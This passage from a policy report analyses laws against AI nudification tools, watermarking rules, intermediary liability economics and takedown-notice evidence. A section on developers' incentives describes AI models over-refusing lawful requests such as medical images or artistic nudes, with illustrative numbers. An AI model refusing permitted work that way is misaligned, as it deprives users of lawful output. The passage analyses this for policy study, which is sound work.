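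The EU regulation recognises the same difficulty. Under its recitals, red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, may be a legal defence, but only where national law provides one. A laboratory could therefore have a defence in one member state but be at legal risk in another. Tests involving adults are easier because adult volunteers can consent.

The United States has no federal law that bans nudification tools themselves. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under California's unfair competition law, arguing that they violated existing laws on deepfake pornography, intimate images and child abuse material. This approach needs no new statute, but the city has to identify each operator and prove its case. A more direct bill, introduced in Minnesota in 2025, would require operators to keep their tools from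 people in the state and set a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, also covers companies that keep deepfake sites running, such as web hosts and payment processors. If such a company receives evidence that it is serving an unlawful deepfake pornography site and doesn't stop within 30 days, it is presumed to be helping to break the law. Victims can claim up to $250,000.

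AB 621 works like notice-and-takedown one step upstream, because the notice identifies a service instead of a picture. Its 30-day period is much longer than the 48 hours the Take It Down Act allows, but one successful notice could disable a tool that makes thousands of images. Suppliers are also easier to find than operators. On the day the EU ban took effect, Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that the leading nudification sites still relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google. A web host sued under AB 621 will probably argue that Section 230 protects it, and a site that loses one supplier can look for another.

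### Marking and labelling

Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to mark what their systems generate so that software can detect it as AI-made. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. It does not apply to tools that only help with standard editing or leave the input substantially unchanged (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Tools that remove someone's clothes are not exempt on these grounds, because that is clearly a substantial change.

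Developers can put the mark in the metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture, or in a watermark, a pattern of small changes to the picture itself. A screenshot removes the metadata, and heavy editing can damage a watermark. The Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standards, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, so developers need to combine several. They can sign a code of practice on marking or justify their own methods to regulators. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are also non-binding, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains, though national authorities are likely to follow them.

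China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover platforms, app stores and users as well as developers. Developers must add a label that people can see or hear, plus hidden metadata with the service's name or code and a reference number for the item. Platforms must check for that metadata and tell viewers whether an item is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected to be AI-made. App stores must check whether the apps they list generate content and how those apps label it. The measures also forbid users from maliciously removing or forging labels.

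None of this prevents anyone from making or posting a picture. A mark helps later, when a platform, a journalist or a court has to decide whether a file is AI-generated. How much it helps depends on the type of harm. If a voter sees a fake speech by a candidate, a mark can show that it is fake, which is what the voter needs to know. A mark is much less help to a girl whose classmates are passing round a fake nude of her, because the platform needs to know whether she consented, and a mark can't show that.

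China's hidden labels could also help her because they identify the service, so a complaint about a picture could lead back to the developer, who could close the account or repair the filter. The mark the EU requires shows only that the picture is artificial. Neither system helps much against people who intend to break the law. An operator that ignores a ban with fines of up to €35 million is unlikely to comply with a marking rule whose maximum fine is €15 million, and anyone who runs an open-weight model at home can usually turn off the watermark.

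### What criminal law already required

Some developers risked prosecution long before these laws. German criminal law, for example, punishes anyone who intentionally helps another person commit a crime, and a developer can provide that help by supplying a generator.

The argument is strongest for child sexual abuse material. German law punishes the possession of realistic images of this kind even if a computer made them, so a user who generates one commits a crime. The harder issue is the developer's intent. German courts have long had to decide when people who supply ordinary goods and services are guilty of helping the criminals who buy them. Their help is criminal if they know that the customer is interested only in committing a crime. It normally isn't if they merely think misuse is possible, unless the risk is so high and obvious that they can be said to have made the crime their own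 concern.

Under this test, someone who advertises a model for making abuse images runs a serious risk of conviction, while the developer of a general model with working filters runs little risk. The difficult case is a manager who repeatedly receives reports that the company's generator makes such images but changes nothing. Each report makes it less believable that the manager saw misuse as a remote possibility. Filters and complaint-handling records therefore mattered before the EU ban as evidence of what people at the company knew and accepted.

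The EU ban requires less proof than accomplice liability under German criminal law. A German prosecutor has to prove what a particular person knew, because German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies, and carelessness isn't enough to make someone an accomplice. A regulator enforcing the EU ban has to show only that a company's safeguards were inadequate. Accomplice liability also requires the user to have committed a crime. Where it is lawful to make a fake nude of an adult and keep it private, a developer can't be liable as an accomplice for helping a user do so.

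### Who remains out of reach

| Law | Who has a duty | Who is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Developers that offer systems in the EU, professional users | Private individuals, pages that only link to tools |
| UK offences on tools | Makers and suppliers of nudification tools | Probably general generators with weak filters, and in practice many suppliers abroad |
| California's AB 621 | Deepfake sites and companies that knowingly support them | People who run a model on their own computer |
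| EU marking duty | Developers of generative systems | Private users who remove the marks |
| China's labelling measures | Generation services, platforms, app stores and users in China | Tools that people run privately, services outside China |
| German accomplice liability | Individuals who knowingly help with a crime | Careless developers |

Pages that only link to AI generation tools are an important gap in these laws. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Those 46 are about one in six of the Parliament's women, but only eight members appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. For 22 members, the researchers found pages that placed links to AI generation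 tools next to the member's biography or portrait. Such a page may contain no fake picture for the member to report, and its owner offers no AI system for the EU to ban. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these "gateway" sites.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that developers don't know what the EU standard requires. Article 5 refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the recitals also allow safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If people try 100,000 times a month to undress someone with a chatbot, and its filters stop 99% of those attempts, the chatbot still makes 1,000 fake nudes a month. The filters greatly reduce the number of fake nudes, but few of the women pictured would say they reliably prevent them.

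Defenders of vague standards usually argue that a precise list of filters would be out of date within a year and would show abusers what to get around. That is a good reason not to write the filters into the law, but developers still have an incentive to block too much. A company risks a fine if it blocks too little and no fine under this ban if it blocks too much, so a cautious developer may refuse medical images, artistic nudes and swimwear even though the recitals leave room for them. Under the Take It Down Act, platforms have much the same reason to remove too much. Final guidelines with worked examples of lawful requests would help, as would a rough indication of how many failures regulators will tolerate.

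Open-weight developers can't repair copies that other people have already downloaded. The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not systems that fall under Article 5. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, warned during the negotiations that making these developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. Köver (2026) replies in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the new rules account for this by making anyone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards responsible for the result as a new system. According to the recitals, corrective measures must also be reasonable given how the developer released the system.

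This division of responsibility between the first developer and a company that builds a nudification site is fair. Mantzarlis found that at least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ban clearly applies to the operators of those sites. Alibaba's position depends on whether making Qwen undress people takes "significant technical modification". If a short prompt is enough, Alibaba may have to show that its safeguards were reasonable. A LoRA trained on one person's photos is harder to classify. It is easy to make, but it isn't a working system by itself, and the person who shares it may be an anonymous hobbyist. The reply to AlgorithmWatch protects open-weight developers partly by shifting responsibility to people whom regulators will struggle to find.

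Other critics doubt that new rules help while authorities fail to enforce the ones they have. Early evidence partly supports them. On 2 December, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The tenth, a site under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with an AI-generated photo of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. The test does not prove a violation, because the ban protects only real, identifiable people, but it suggests that the sites rely on checkboxes. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either to see how the sites process photos or to have a legal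 way to test them with photos that real people have donated for this purpose.

One day is too short a time to judge a law, though operators had known the deadline since July. The weakness of the authorities is more worrying. National regulators enforce most of the ban, and Austria had not named one by the day the ban took effect, according to a press release from its Green party (Grüne, 2026). Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier. The EU's AI Office supervises systems inside the largest platforms and those whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. If a national authority asks the EU office to act on one of these systems, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

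The fines may also do little to deter small operators. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky notes that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. A nudification company with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, which it might accept as a business expense. National authorities can also order a system off the EU market, which is a more serious threat if they can enforce the order against an operator abroad. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the law applies to developers outside the EU, but an operator with no staff or money in Europe can ignore an order for some time.

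The Commission has begun with companies it can reach more easily. On the first day of the ban, it used the Digital Services Act to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. These companies have offices and assets in Europe, and small operators depend on them to find customers.

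## Economic theory of who should act, and when

Since the 1980s, economists and lawyers have studied when the law should enlist companies such as app stores to stop other people's misconduct, and whether a duty should apply before or after harm occurs. They wrote mostly about factories, delivery vans and computer viruses, but their reasoning applies fairly well to generative models as long as we treat when a duty applies and who bears it as separate questions.

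### Liability after harm or rules beforehand

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) is the best-known account of when the law should act. It compares two ways of making people careful: liability, which makes them pay for the harm they cause, and safety regulation, which makes them take set precautions whether or not harm follows. Which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person who causes the harm can pay for it, whether anyone is likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

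Notice-and-takedown is a limited kind of liability, since the platform owes nothing until it ignores a complaint. Upstream controls can come from regulation or liability. The EU ban sets a standard in advance, and fear of a copyright suit can also push a developer to add filters.

Shavell (1983) put part of this comparison into mathematics in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A company that spends x on care causes an accident with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. If the accident does harm h, the best x for society minimises x + p(x)h. Under liability, the company instead minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues and y is what the company owns.

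Suppose that the chance of harm is p(x) = 1/(1 + x), where x is spending on filters in thousands of dollars, and that an image generator could cause $100,000 of harm. The best amount to spend is $9,000, which cuts the chance of harm to 10%. If victims sue only a quarter of the time, the developer acts as though the harm were $25,000 and spends $4,000. If it also has only $16,000 in assets, its expected damages if harm occurs fall to $4,000, so it spends $1,000 and the chance of harm is 50%.

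Regulation has a different weakness. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows only the average risk across companies, so it sets one standard for all of them. If the average harm were $64,000, the best standard would be $7,000. That is too little for the developer above and too much for one whose tool could cause only $25,000 of harm.

Shavell found that combining liability with a regulatory standard is usually best. If victims sued 81% of the time, the riskiest developer would spend $8,000 on precautions without being required to, provided it could pay damages. The regulator could then set the standard below $7,000, which would burden safer developers less. When few victims sue or few developers pay damages, liability adds nothing to the precautions the standard already requires.

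### The four factors applied

The chance of a lawsuit is very low for synthetic NCII. One reason, which Shavell mentions, is that harm can be hard to trace to its source, as with a fake nude on an anonymous forum. Many victims also never learn that the picture exists. In the United States, Section 230 blocks most suits against platforms, and the Take It Down Act leaves enforcement of its removal rule to the FTC. Copyright owners are in a much better position because they know their own catalogues and have a financial reason to search for copies. Notice rules should therefore work better for songs than for fake nudes, even if the procedure is identical.

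Economists often suggest raising damages to make up for a low chance that wrongdoers are sued. If only one wrongdoer in four pays, that one would owe four times the harm it caused. Statutory damages for copyright infringement can have this effect. But raising damages does not add to deterrence if the developer already could not pay the original amount.

Meta and Google can pay almost any single claim, while an anonymous nudification operator or a hobbyist who shares LoRAs probably can't. On Shavell's reasoning, the law should regulate the small operators before harm occurs. But his model assumes that a company must meet the standard before it may operate. An operator abroad can ignore the EU ban about as easily as a lawsuit, and regulation then loses most of its advantage.

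Knowledge is more evenly divided. A developer knows how often its filters fail and what better ones would cost, which is a reason not to mandate a detailed list of filters. The victim knows whether she consented, and she can tell the platform in a notice. A regulator that collects complaints about every service may see a type of abuse growing before any one company does. Shavell extended his model to this situation and found that companies that underestimate a common risk take too little care even if they would have to pay in full for the harm, a problem that regulation can correct.

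A complaint system incurs most of its costs after something has gone wrong, whereas a filter has to run on every request. Suppose that screening costs a hundredth of a cent per request and one request in 100,000 is harmful. Screening then costs $10 per harmful request, which is less than the harm done by a fake nude of a teenager but more than the harm done by a fan's drawing of a cartoon character.

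Shavell thought society was broadly right to leave ordinary injuries to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. By his criteria, synthetic NCII resembles pollution, because victims often can't trace the source and many of those responsible can't pay. Defamation is closer to an ordinary injury, because the victim usually finds out and the developer often lacks the evidence to tell whether a statement is false when its model writes it.

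### Making a third party the gatekeeper

The law professor Reinier Kraakman took up the choice of who should act. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. He set four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
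2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop it.
3. The gatekeeper can stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can lead the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

A company that sells nude images of people's classmates is not a gatekeeper under the definition, because it profits directly from the misconduct. The developer of a general image model is a gatekeeper, but the third condition is the hardest for it to meet, because a student who is refused can download an open-weight model instead. A platform is harder to get around if the student wants classmates to see the picture, because the picture has to appear where they are. Platforms have more trouble with the fourth condition, because they usually need a notice to learn that the person pictured did not consent.

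Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, made a broader case for liability, arguing that internet access companies should bear some responsibility for the viruses and worms their subscribers spread. They start with cases where holding a third party liable is unnecessary. If a delivery driver is easy to identify and can pay for any accident, the driver and the retailer can settle in their contract who checks the van and who bears the risk. The law needs to involve the retailer when the driver can't pay or can't be found, or when bargaining is too difficult. Fake nudes raise the same problems, since their makers are often anonymous and poor, and the victims never had a chance to bargain with anyone.

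Lichtman and Posner then consider control, meaning whether the third party can detect or deter the misconduct. An access company can notice odd traffic patterns, but the operator of an image generator sees much more. They also consider whether liability should make a company pay for harm it cannot prevent, so that its prices reflect that harm and people use the product less. They doubt that this is enough to justify liability for access companies, because new subscribers also benefit other people in ways the company isn't paid for. The same doubt applies to charging a developer for every misuse of its model.

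Some scholars distrust companies that give up control and then cite their lack of control as a defense. One example is a taxi business that makes each cab a separate corporation. A critic could make the same objection to a developer that publishes an open-weight model. The comparison is imperfect because splitting up a taxi fleet does nothing for the public, while an open model lets researchers and small firms inspect and adapt it. But the comparison does support requiring precautions before release, when the developer still has control.

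Lichtman and Posner do not think control alone is enough to justify liability. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring its customers more closely, but they think holding it liable would be a mistake because the monitoring would reduce privacy and interfere with legitimate calls. Encrypted messaging services can make a similar argument about intimate images.

### Why platforms remove too much

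The most common objection to intermediary liability is that it makes companies too cautious. Hamdani argued in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* that internet access providers do not capture the full value of the conduct they must police. A platform is penalized for leaving up an unlawful post, but the speaker and the audience bear nearly all the loss when it removes a lawful one.

Suppose that leaving an unlawful post up does $900 of harm and removing a lawful one does $100. Removal is then worthwhile if the chance that the post is unlawful exceeds 10%. Now suppose that the platform earns 50 cents from the post and expects to pay $1,000 if the post is unlawful and stays up. It does best by removing anything with more than a 0.05% chance of being unlawful. It therefore takes down every disputed post whose chance of being unlawful is between 0.05% and 10%, although the public would be better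 off if those posts stayed up.

Platforms can also have an incentive to leave unlawful posts up. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021) models a platform that earns money from advertising or subscriptions and whose users differ in how much harmful content they tolerate. The platform's most profitable policy can be strict or lax. In the example above, a post that earns more than $1,000 stays up even if the platform is certain it is unlawful. A notice law with a fixed penalty could therefore lead platforms to remove too many obscure lawful posts and too few popular unlawful ones.

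Lichtman and Posner reply that many sellers earn little from an additional customer, and nobody treats this as a reason to excuse them from taking care. They think the real problem is that subscribers benefit other people. Restaurants also benefit neighbouring shops, but towns still enforce the health code. Lichtman and Posner would keep the liability and use a tax break or other subsidy to keep subscribers online. They add that viruses drive people offline too, so immunity does not protect participation as well as it seems. Likewise, a woman who closes her accounts after a fake nude of her circulates has lost some of her own speech.

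This reply works better for viruses than for posts. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to spread a virus, but takedown requests can target parody, news and criticism. A government also can't sensibly pay platforms for each lawful post they keep. The nearest equivalent is to make wrongful removals cost platforms money, as the EU's appeal system does.

### Why developers refuse too much

Developers have a similar incentive, since they can be fined under the EU ban for blocking too little but not for blocking too much. Unlike a removal, a filter setting applies to every user at once, and because harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate can make mistaken refusals outnumber correct ones. If a model receives a million lawful requests and 1,000 harmful ones, a filter that stops 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful ones makes 900 correct refusals and 10,000 mistaken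 ones. A refusal also leaves no picture for people outside the company to see and no post to restore.

On the other hand, developers often sell directly to the people they refuse. An illustrator who keeps getting refusals can cancel their subscription, whereas the audience of a deleted parody may not know it existed. Competition therefore discourages over-refusal more than over-removal, at least where customers have other good models available.

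### When several companies could prevent the same harm

Recent economic models cover chains of companies, which is closer to how people make and spread synthetic images. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) analyzes a platform that connects users with firms, some of them harmful. Platform liability is unnecessary if those firms can pay for all the harm they do. Otherwise, making the platform pay for the rest gives it a reason to raise its prices and screen firms. The best level of liability depends partly on whether users have to consent to the interaction. A shopper can avoid a marketplace with bad sellers, but a girl in a fake nude never chose to deal with the platform or the generator, so market pressure does little to protect her.

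Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, found that compulsory liability for online marketplaces can leave consumers better or worse off, and is less likely to help when sellers can't pay. Despite the apparent conflict with Hua and Spier, the two models agree more closely when the platform can screen out such sellers, because liability then encourages it to do so. For an app store, the issue is whether it can tell a nudification tool from an ordinary photo editor before listing it.

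Regulating only one company in the chain can also make things worse. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a general developer that builds a system and a specialist that adapts it, and the two bargain over revenue. Weak safety rules for the specialist alone can reduce safety, plausibly because the general developer does less safety work when it knows the specialist must meet a minimum. Stronger, well-placed standards for both companies can benefit both, because each can count on the other to do its share of the safety work. The EU ban covers developers at both levels. Britain's offence on nudification tools mainly covers the specialist, but it is a criminal prohibition, so a result about weak standards is not evidence against it.

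When either of two parties could have prevented a harm, a rule that holds liable the one that could have done so most cheaply can fail, as Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance*. If neither knows the other's costs, neither can predict whom the court will blame. Cost is also hard to judge in AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the companies that adapt models work where the harm occurs, but are often smaller and less technically capable than the original developers.

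*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests looking at each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. For a nudification site built on Alibaba's Qwen, the site's operator is best placed to prevent the harm and Alibaba is best able to pay. A rule that holds only one of them liable gives up some prevention or some compensation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Shavell, that any party not exposed to liability will probably invest too little in prevention. It adds that no jurisdiction has allocated this liability deliberately. The EU has done so for intimate images, but the claim fairly describes American copyright law, where a case about an internet access company may decide AI developers' liability.

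### An illustrative model

A small model shows how coverage, reporting, delay and displacement interact. The numbers below are invented. All shares are proportions of views, so a picture that a million people would see counts for more than one that ten people would see.

Share of harmful views averted by notice = c × r × s

Here c is the share of harmful views that occur on platforms the law covers, and r is the share of those views that belong to items someone reports. The variable s is the share of a reported item's views still to come when the platform removes it, so s shrinks the longer removal takes.

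Share of harmful views averted upstream = m × b × (1 − d)

In this formula, m is the share of harmful views that come from items made with models the law covers, b is the share of those that the controls block, and d is the share of blocked items that users then make with another tool.

| Rule | Assumptions | Harmful views averted |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | c = 0.7, r = 0.3, s = 0.4 | 8.4% |
| Upstream, most models bound | m = 0.6, b = 0.9, d = 0.5 | 27% |
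| Upstream, few models bound and easy switching | m = 0.2, b = 0.9, d = 0.8 | 3.6% |

The ranking reverses even though the filter is equally good in both upstream cases. Upstream controls do better than notice until displacement reaches about 84% if most models are bound, but only until about 53% if few are. Improving a developer's filter from 90% to 99% raises the last figure in the table only from 3.6% to about 4%.

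Even if platforms removed every reported item before anyone saw it, notice would avert only c × r, or 21%, which is less than 27%. Doubling the share of harmful views that victims report would raise the original figure from 8.4% to 16.8%, so a service that helps victims find pictures could do more good than cutting the deadline from 48 hours to 24.

Using both rules averts about 33% when upstream controls bind most generative models, if notice-and-takedown works as well on content that gets past those controls as on other content. It may work less well, because people who switch to obscure tools may also post on obscure sites. The economic model also leaves out the benefit of preventing pictures that only a blackmailer and the victim would see, so it understates the value of upstream controls for harms that begin when someone makes the picture.

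Counting the lawful content lost under each approach changes the comparison again. Suppose that a million harmful views would occur without any rule. Notice-and-takedown prevents 84,000 of them, and upstream controls prevent 270,000 if they bind most models. Suppose also that over-removal loses 20,000 views of lawful posts, and over-refusal prevents lawful pictures that would have had 300,000 views. Let w be the harm of losing one lawful view relative to the benefit of preventing one harmful view.

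Net benefit = harmful views averted − w × lawful views lost

Let w be the weight given to wrongly suppressed content relative to harmful content that stays up. If w is 0.5, notice is worth 74,000 averted views and upstream controls are worth 120,000. If w is 1, notice is worth 64,000 and upstream controls are worth minus 30,000, which means they do more harm than good. Upstream controls are worth more than notice only when w is below about 0.66. For fake nudes of children, most people would set w far below that. For election satire, many would set it above 1, because a wrongly suppressed joke about a candidate may matter more than a misleading one that stays up.

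Neither figure for lawful losses is fixed. Faster removal raises s, but *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) warns that it may also lower accuracy, which would add to the 20,000. Displacement reduces lawful users' losses under an upstream rule, since an illustrator refused by one model can often use another. Easier switching reduces those losses further, but it also weakens the protection the rule gives everyone else.

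## Records of takedown notices and automated matching

To test the prediction that platforms remove too much, researchers need to see real notices, and most companies keep theirs private. The main exception is Lumen, a Harvard archive to which companies such as Google send copies of the removal demands they receive. Holland and Bavitz (2019) of Lumen told a European Commission consultation that no law requires this, and that each company chooses which notices and details to share. Most of the evidence therefore concerns copyright and comes from Google.

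### What a sample of 1,826 requests showed

The most thorough study of the archive is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). It covers 288,675 notices from May to October 2013. Because one notice can list hundreds of links, these notices contained more than 108 million requests. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,826 requests. They and a team of law students then compared the work named in each request with the material at the link.

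In 4.2% of the requests, or about 4.5 million over the six months, the link led to the wrong work. Some of these mistakes apparently came from software that searches for keywords. A notice about songs by Usher listed a film called *The House of Usher*, and one about the HBO series *Girls* listed an episode of *New Girl*.

A much larger share of requests, 28.4%, had features that made their validity doubtful. In 10.6% of requests, the material was hard to find, usually because the link led to a page of search results. Another 7.3% targeted mashups, covers and other material that might be fair use. A badly written request can still be about a pirated film, so 28.4% is not an error rate. On the other hand, the material had already disappeared in 26% of cases, and the researchers assumed those requests were justified unless something else suggested otherwise.

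These figures are historical and cover only one company. Google Web Search received 99.8% of the requests, and more than 95% came from senders Google had approved in advance. Over two thirds targeted torrent and file-search sites, where most of the material was probably pirated. About one in 25 requests still named the wrong work, even though the senders were experienced and the targets were easy.

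A higher share of requests, 70.2%, were doubtful in a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, which came mostly from individuals and small businesses. One woman had sent more than half of the sample, and without her requests the doubtful share was 36.8%. She was in a dispute over modelling photographs of herself, and most of her requests pointed to written posts that she considered defamatory or threatening, so she was using copyright law against something that looks much more like harassment.

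Automation can't fully explain questionable notices. Urban and Laura Quilter examined 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, when people still wrote most notices by hand, and had serious questions about the copyright claim in 31% of them.

### Billions of links a year

Google received only 734 notices in that earlier study period, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow. In 2025, copyright owners asked Google Search to remove more than five billion links, or nearly 10,000 a minute, according to *A DMCA “Bot War”*, an article on TorrentFreak, a news site that covers piracy. Van der Sar found in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* that the total for 2026 had reached 5.25 billion by 28 November.

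Google removed about 54% of the links reported in 2025. Another 35% were not in its search index, 8% were duplicates, and Google took no action on about 3%. Its reasons for refusing a request include missing information, fair use and misuse of the process.

The 3% figure covers only the problems that Google noticed, so the other 97% of requests were not necessarily valid. TorrentFreak thinks that software approves most requests unless something is clearly wrong. Google usually catches mistaken requests about well-known sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. A mistaken request about an obscure blog is more likely to succeed, and the blog's owner may never learn why visitors stopped coming.

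The links that were not in the index are more relevant to a comparison with upstream controls, because Google accepts notices about pages it has not yet indexed and keeps those pages out of search results. A copyright owner can therefore block a search result before anyone sees it, as long as its software can find or guess the address first. By November 2026, links not in the index made up 54% of all those reported. Most of the increase came from Aylo, Pornhub's parent company.

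A few senders account for much of the volume. Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, reported over 3.2 billion links in 2025. In late September 2026 it was reporting about 10 million a day, but from 2 to 6 October it reported fewer than 25,000 a day. Van der Sar could not find out why. Book piracy presumably did not fall as sharply over those five days, so changes in the number of notices are a poor guide to changes in infringement.

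### Why so few people object

Urban and colleagues found no counter-notices in either of their samples. That proves little, because Section 512 does not require search engines to tell website owners about a complaint. Their interviews with nearly three dozen online companies and notice senders are better evidence. Only one respondent received more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and many received none, including some large services that handled thousands of notices.

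The online companies did not take this as a sign that users agreed with the removals. One said that typical notices are worded so threateningly that users are too afraid to reply. A user who objects and turns out to be wrong could face statutory damages. Objecting also gives the complainant the user's name and address, and one company described cases where allegedly abusive ex-husbands had complained about their ex-wives' pictures to find out where the women lived. Many users also know too little about copyright to judge whether they have a case.

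At a company that permanently closes accounts after three strikes, users rarely contested the first two notices but were much more willing to contest the third. The third notice was no more likely to be mistaken than the first, but users had more to lose.

Some objections are also dishonest. One sender of nearly 9,000 notices to Google had received seven counter-notices in two years. Two resulted from the sender's own errors. The other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites, whose operators knew that nobody would sue them there.

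In a survey published in 2017, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to various threats, including a legal notice about something they had posted. Many expected to be more cautious about what they posted afterwards, even if it was lawful. This is weaker evidence than a record of their behaviour, because people don't always do what they predict in a survey. But if their predictions are even partly right, notices also deter people from posting some lawful material, which archives of removals don't include because it was never posted.

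### YouTube's automated claims

YouTube publishes the best current figures on objections. Its Content ID system compares each uploaded video with reference files supplied by copyright owners. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience or take its advertising revenue. Other copyright owners have to request removals through tools such as a public web form.

| 2025 | Content ID | Public web form |
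|---|---|---|
| Copyright owners using it | 4,454 | 295,531 |
| Usual result | The owner takes the advertising revenue | The video comes down |
| Share that uploaders contested | 0.51% | 9.9% |

Content ID made about 2.5 billion claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them and won 67.42% of those disputes. Both YouTube's defenders and its critics can cite these figures. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, treated the company's first figures as proof that overblocking is real.

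An uploader can win a dispute even when the copyright claim was valid. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires if the copyright owner does not respond to a dispute within 30 days. Google's *Transparency Report* for late 2023 attributed uploaders' wins to owners who had released the claim or missed the deadline. An owner may well drop a valid claim because it is worth only a few cents.

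Uploaders successfully disputed about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. Suppose all of those claims were mistaken. If everyone who receives a mistaken claim disputes it and wins, the error rate is 0.35%. If only one in ten does, the rate is 3.5%, or about 87 million mistaken claims a year. YouTube's figures are consistent with either rate.

The table shows that uploaders contest removals requested through the web form about 19 times as often as Content ID claims. One reason is probably that a removal takes down their video and may count as a strike against their account. Another is that more of the web-form requests are unfounded. YouTube's reviewers thought that over 6% of those made in 2025 probably involved a false claim to own the copyright. The published totals are not enough to separate these two effects.

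Dispute rates within Content ID are similarly hard to interpret. Uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automated ones in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The software may be more accurate, but people may also handle harder cases, such as short clips that the software misses, where uploaders are more likely to dispute a claim whether or not it is valid.

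"Overblocking" is also a slightly misleading word for what Content ID does, because copyright owners chose to take the advertising revenue on more than 90% of claims. In *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, Grosse Ruse-Khan notes that most of the debate has been about blocking and examines this transfer of money instead. A film critic who lawfully shows a short clip can lose the income from a review that stays online. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) describes videos in which creators challenge claims against them and criticise the system as a whole. YouTube's dispute rate does not include these public complaints unless the creator also files a dispute.

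A better way to measure errors is to send the system material whose status is already known, because this does not depend on anyone's willingness to complain. In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this by uploading several thousand videos in private mode, and judged the technology behind Content ID to be advanced. Such a test still depends on researchers choosing videos that resemble what people really upload.

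### From notices to upload filters

Content ID goes well beyond what Section 512 requires. Urban and colleagues describe how companies come to adopt such systems. Most of the online companies they studied still received few notices and had people read them. A minority received so many automated notices that they began to process them automatically. Some of these companies then installed filters or let trusted copyright owners remove material themselves, partly because that was easier than handling the same complaints repeatedly.

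Small companies feared that the law would eventually require automated matching from them too. Estimates of what Google spent developing Content ID start at $60 million. In 2011, one medium-sized file host paid $10,000 to $12,000 a month to license another company's filter, not including the cost of integrating it and handling appeals.

Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive came close to making filters compulsory. It applies to services that profit from organising and promoting large amounts of copyrighted material that users upload. Such a service is liable for infringing uploads unless it has made its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out specific works that copyright owners have identified. It must also remove a work after a notice and try to stop it from being uploaded again, a requirement known as staydown. New companies with a turnover below €10 million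 have lighter duties for their first three years.

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the filtering duties because they violated freedom of expression. The court decided the case, C-401/19, in April 2022. It agreed that the largest services would in practice have to check uploads in advance with automatic tools, and that this restricts expression. It upheld Article 17 anyway because of the safeguards that come with it:

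1. A service may not use a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones and so blocks lawful material.
2. A service has to block a work only if the copyright owner has provided the relevant and necessary information about it.
3. A service does not have to block material if it would first need to make its own assessment of whether the upload is lawful.
4. Users must be able to rely on exceptions such as quotation and parody, and services must tell them about these exceptions.
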